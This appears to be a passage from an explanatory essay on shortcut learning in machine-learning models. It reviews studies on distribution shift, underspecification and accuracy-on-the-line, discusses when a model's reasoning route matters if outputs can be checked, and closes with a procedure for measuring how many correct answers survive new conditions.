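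A more recent example involves the threshold that turns a classifier's score into a yes or no. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes two networks whose thresholds were set on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. On CheXpert, a collection from another hospital, one network detected 0.8% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4%. Yet it still ranked patients well, giving a patient with edema a higher score than a patient without it more than 82% of the time.

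The network therefore kept most of its ability to tell patients apart, but its threshold no longer suited the images. A new threshold might restore many of the lost detections, although choosing one requires labelled cases from the new hospital. This kind of failure lowers both r and q in the formula, so blaming all of it on shortcuts would exaggerate the spurious share.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

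Two models can have the same accuracy but rely on different routes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

In one experiment, 50 copies of an image classifier differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

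The researchers found similar differences in medical and language models. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. Language models that had to decide which person a pronoun referred to ranged in accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual percentage of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some copies relied on stereotypes much more than others.

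D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the test score. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A classifier that uses the ink will score higher than one that uses only the skin, so choosing the highest score favours the shortcut. With underspecification, the sound route does just as well on the test, and which one the model learns depends on chance. Developers could then train several copies and keep the one that does best under the new conditions. That would be less useful with the ink marks, since training would push every copy towards using them.

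### Do measured shortcuts predict failure?

If the spurious share predicts performance on new data, models that rely more on shortcuts should do worse there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* with models that find the answer to a question in a given passage, all trained on the same dataset, SQuAD. They measured reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each one, they compared a model's accuracy on questions where the shortcut works with its accuracy where it doesn't.

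They then compared the ranking by shortcut reliance with rankings by accuracy on several datasets. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order.

| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with ranking by shortcut reliance | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
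| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD, held-out questions | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

Agreement was highest on a fifth new dataset, TriviaQA, with τ above 0.8. On NaturalQuestions, shortcut reliance barely predicted which models would do better. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied 23% more on shortcuts.

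Štefánik and colleagues attribute these differences partly to shortcuts that the datasets share, which keep q high. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied on the known shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was still the best dataset for exposing them. The researchers suspect that unusual text formats also matter. The experiment used small, older models.

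Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, give evidence that a spurious route in large language models can survive a drastic change. They tested eight models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, then deleted all the nouns from the sentences. Models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, a familiar benchmark, and 14–29% on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool models.

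A model that passes a perturbation test may still be using a shortcut, so the MNLI result may not show robust understanding. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the result to cues in the words left after the nouns were removed. When they instead removed the function words that carry such cues, the advantage reversed. They found no link between robustness and how often the test items appeared in training data, which is evidence against the explanation that the models had memorised the benchmark.

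Recalled answers are much less likely to be right when a question is changed so that its correct answer differs. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) uses 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles that look familiar but have different answers. Models often gave the stock solution anyway. If a model always does this, q is zero for those questions. Unintended rules don't always fail on a new case. In the study of grid puzzles by Beger and colleagues, o3 sometimes stated an unintended rule and still gave the correct answer for a new grid.

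Survival rates also depend on the kind and size of the change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models with seven kinds of change. The stronger models handled changes in wording and format well, but all four were fragile when instructions conflicted or a question rested on an impossible premise. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), the accuracy of two open models fell from 100% to nearly zero as the share of altered prompt text rose to 30%. A sound solver would also struggle with some of those prompts, because some alterations deleted parts of the question.

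Training experiments can also test the link. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that identifies training examples likely to teach shortcuts and changes how the model learns from them. The paper reports better accuracy when numbers, phrasing or other conditions change. The formula predicts this improvement if the method lowers t, but the method could also have raised r or q.

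None of these studies labelled a current model's correct answers as sound or spurious and then checked whether those same answers stayed correct when conditions changed. The link between shortcut reliance and failure is well supported in general, but there are no published values of r and q yet for a leading model.

### When accuracy carries over

There is also good evidence that a single test score can predict accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on the original kind of data with their accuracy on new data. When the two accuracies were rescaled in a standard way and plotted against each other, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For one widely used set of small photographs and a re-creation of it, the original score explained 99.7% of the variation in the new one.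 For satellite pictures from later years, it explained 98.4%.

Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the order of the models stayed much the same. This can happen even if every model uses shortcuts. Under the formula, if t, r and q are similar for all models, each keeps roughly the same fraction of its accuracy, so their order changes little. A straight-line relationship between old and new accuracy is therefore compatible with a large spurious share.

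Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Networks that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained wide when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer one reply to these results in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most popular benchmarks don't include the changes that would make shortcuts fail. A dataset from a new place can still contain the cue a shortcut relies on. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that make such cues unreliable.

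Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on four collections of images and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86. But the researchers found a subset of 55,000 test images (77%) on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that had done better on the original data tended to do worse.

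An algorithm chose the 55,000 images because they produced a negative correlation, so the −0.60 isn't an estimate for a typical new hospital. Still, the result is unlikely to be an accident of selection, because the pattern also held for models that weren't used to choose the images, and randomly chosen images showed the usual positive trend. Performance also worsened for recognisable groups of patients, including those with conditions of the lining around the lungs, even as it improved overall. Such subsets vary in size, and the largest in a set of drawings and photographs of objects contained only 6% of the images.

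Models with higher accuracy on the original data usually have higher accuracy on new data too, but this trend can reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to read digits whose colour was a spurious cue. When some training labels were wrong and the networks trained long enough to fit them, the networks with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy on new data. With clean labels, or when training stopped earlier, the usual trend returned.

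The choice of benchmark to represent "new conditions" therefore matters. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that such benchmarks give conflicting results about which methods best reduce reliance on shortcuts, and it criticises the common practice of averaging those results. A hospital that will use one kind of scanner needs to know how well a model performs on images from that scanner, and an average over unrelated changes may be a poor guide to that.

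### Does the route matter if the answers are good?

The researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay agree that reasoning models produce impressive results, but they disagree about what those results show and partly about whether the explanation for them matters.

Melanie Mitchell says that people need a system to get the right answer for the right reason if they are to trust it, but grants that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, works even though nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. In a study of grid puzzles, Mitchell, Beger and colleagues similarly write that unhumanlike reasoning can be desirable for finding new patterns in scientific data, while systems that work with people need to grasp the abstractions people use.

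That study also shows why r matters, because a model can have a sound idea and be unable to carry it out in a new format. When o3 received the puzzles as images instead of text, it stated the intended rule more often than it drew the correct grid.

Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the written steps describe reasoning at all. Quanta reports that his laboratory replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones without lowering its performance on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote invalid ones before correct solutions. His working hypothesis is that the text helps a model retrieve a plausible answer, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. If so, graders who read the text may badly misjudge t. The answers could still be reliable, and Kambhampati accepts that the models can work.

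Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls those results wrong, attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, is strong evidence against any claim that such models can only repeat familiar answers.

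Bubeck is right that a failure in an old model may not apply to a new one, but we can't infer from success on one hard problem how often a model's other correct answers come from shortcuts. Ren and colleagues' graders flagged about a fifth of GPT-5.5's correct answers, though for a different fault from the collapse Apple described. Bubeck himself suggests rerunning the Apple tests on current models, which would address the disagreement more directly than arguing further about old results.

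Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. This is close to asking for a high r, and investigators can test it without settling what the written steps mean. In earlier work on the same issue, Linzen and two colleagues reported in 2019 that language models with similar test scores varied widely in how well they generalised.

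Much of the disagreement between Bubeck and Mitchell arises because they have different uses in mind. Bubeck's main examples are mathematical results that other people can check. Mitchell is also concerned with areas where nobody can easily verify the output. In those areas, the model's route to an answer provides evidence that the answer alone does not.

### When someone can check the output

The route stops mattering for an individual answer if a reliable check covers everything that the user cares about. Let a be the model's accuracy under the new conditions and f the fraction of its wrong answers that the check lets through. If the check passes every correct answer, the fraction of accepted answers that are right is

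a / [a + (1 − a)f]

With a perfect check, f is zero and every accepted answer is right, however the model found it. If f is 1%, accepted answers are right 99.6% of the time for a model with 73% accuracy and 99.7% of the time for one with 78% accuracy. At that rate, the spurious share still affects how many attempts fail, but it hardly affects whether to believe an accepted answer. If f is 50%, the two figures fall to 84% and 88%.

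Computer-checked proofs, including those AI systems produced in 2026, are the clearest example. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. The model may have found a step by guessing, but the finished proof still gives good grounds for the theorem. Someone does have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

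Few other checks are this complete. The tests for a software patch cover only some inputs, and checking a database's final state can miss that an agent broke a rule along the way. AlphaFold's users who don't check a particular prediction can instead rely on its record with similar proteins, but that record is less informative about proteins unlike those in earlier tests.

The route matters most when nobody will check the answer before acting on it. If a classifier misses edema at a new hospital and no doctor reviews the X-ray, the error may stay hidden until the patient gets worse.

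The spurious share also matters for rare cases, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose 2% of the patients in a test have an unusual condition and the model is wrong about all of them. Overall accuracy can still be 98%. At a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the condition, accuracy would be at most 70%.

An adversary who finds the cue a model uses and removes it can reduce q to zero. Model 1 in the first table would then keep 68.4%, and Model 2 would keep 76.7%. An adversary who also chose the questions could ask only those the model answers by the shortcut, and the model's accuracy might fall to almost zero.

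### What to measure before relying on a score

If a reliable check will cover every output, measure the check's error rates and don't worry much about the spurious share. Otherwise, measure how many correct answers survive the change that the model is likely to face:

1. Describe the change concretely, such as a different scanner, longer questions or users who try to deceive the model.
2. Take a random sample of the model's correct answers and have people label each one as sound or spurious. This gives t.
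3. Ask the same questions under the new conditions, including a version that removes any cue the labellers noticed. This gives r and q. Repeating the original questions as well shows how many answers change by chance.
4. Report the results separately for rare cases and for cases where an error would be costly.

Someone who cares about only one change can skip the labels and measure the fraction of correct answers that stay correct after it. The labels help with changes that nobody has tested. If r is likely to stay the same, A(1 − t)r is a cautious estimate of the accuracy carried over, because it assumes that every spurious answer fails.

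The sample doesn't have to be huge. Among 300 correct answers with a spurious share of 20%, about 60 would be spurious. If a quarter of those survived, the 95% margin of error for q would be about 11 percentage points, which changes the accuracy Model 1 carries over by only 2 points. With a spurious share of 5%, only 15 answers would be spurious and the margin would be about 22 points. But q matters less when few answers depend on it, so this uncertainty changes Model 2's result by less than 1 point.
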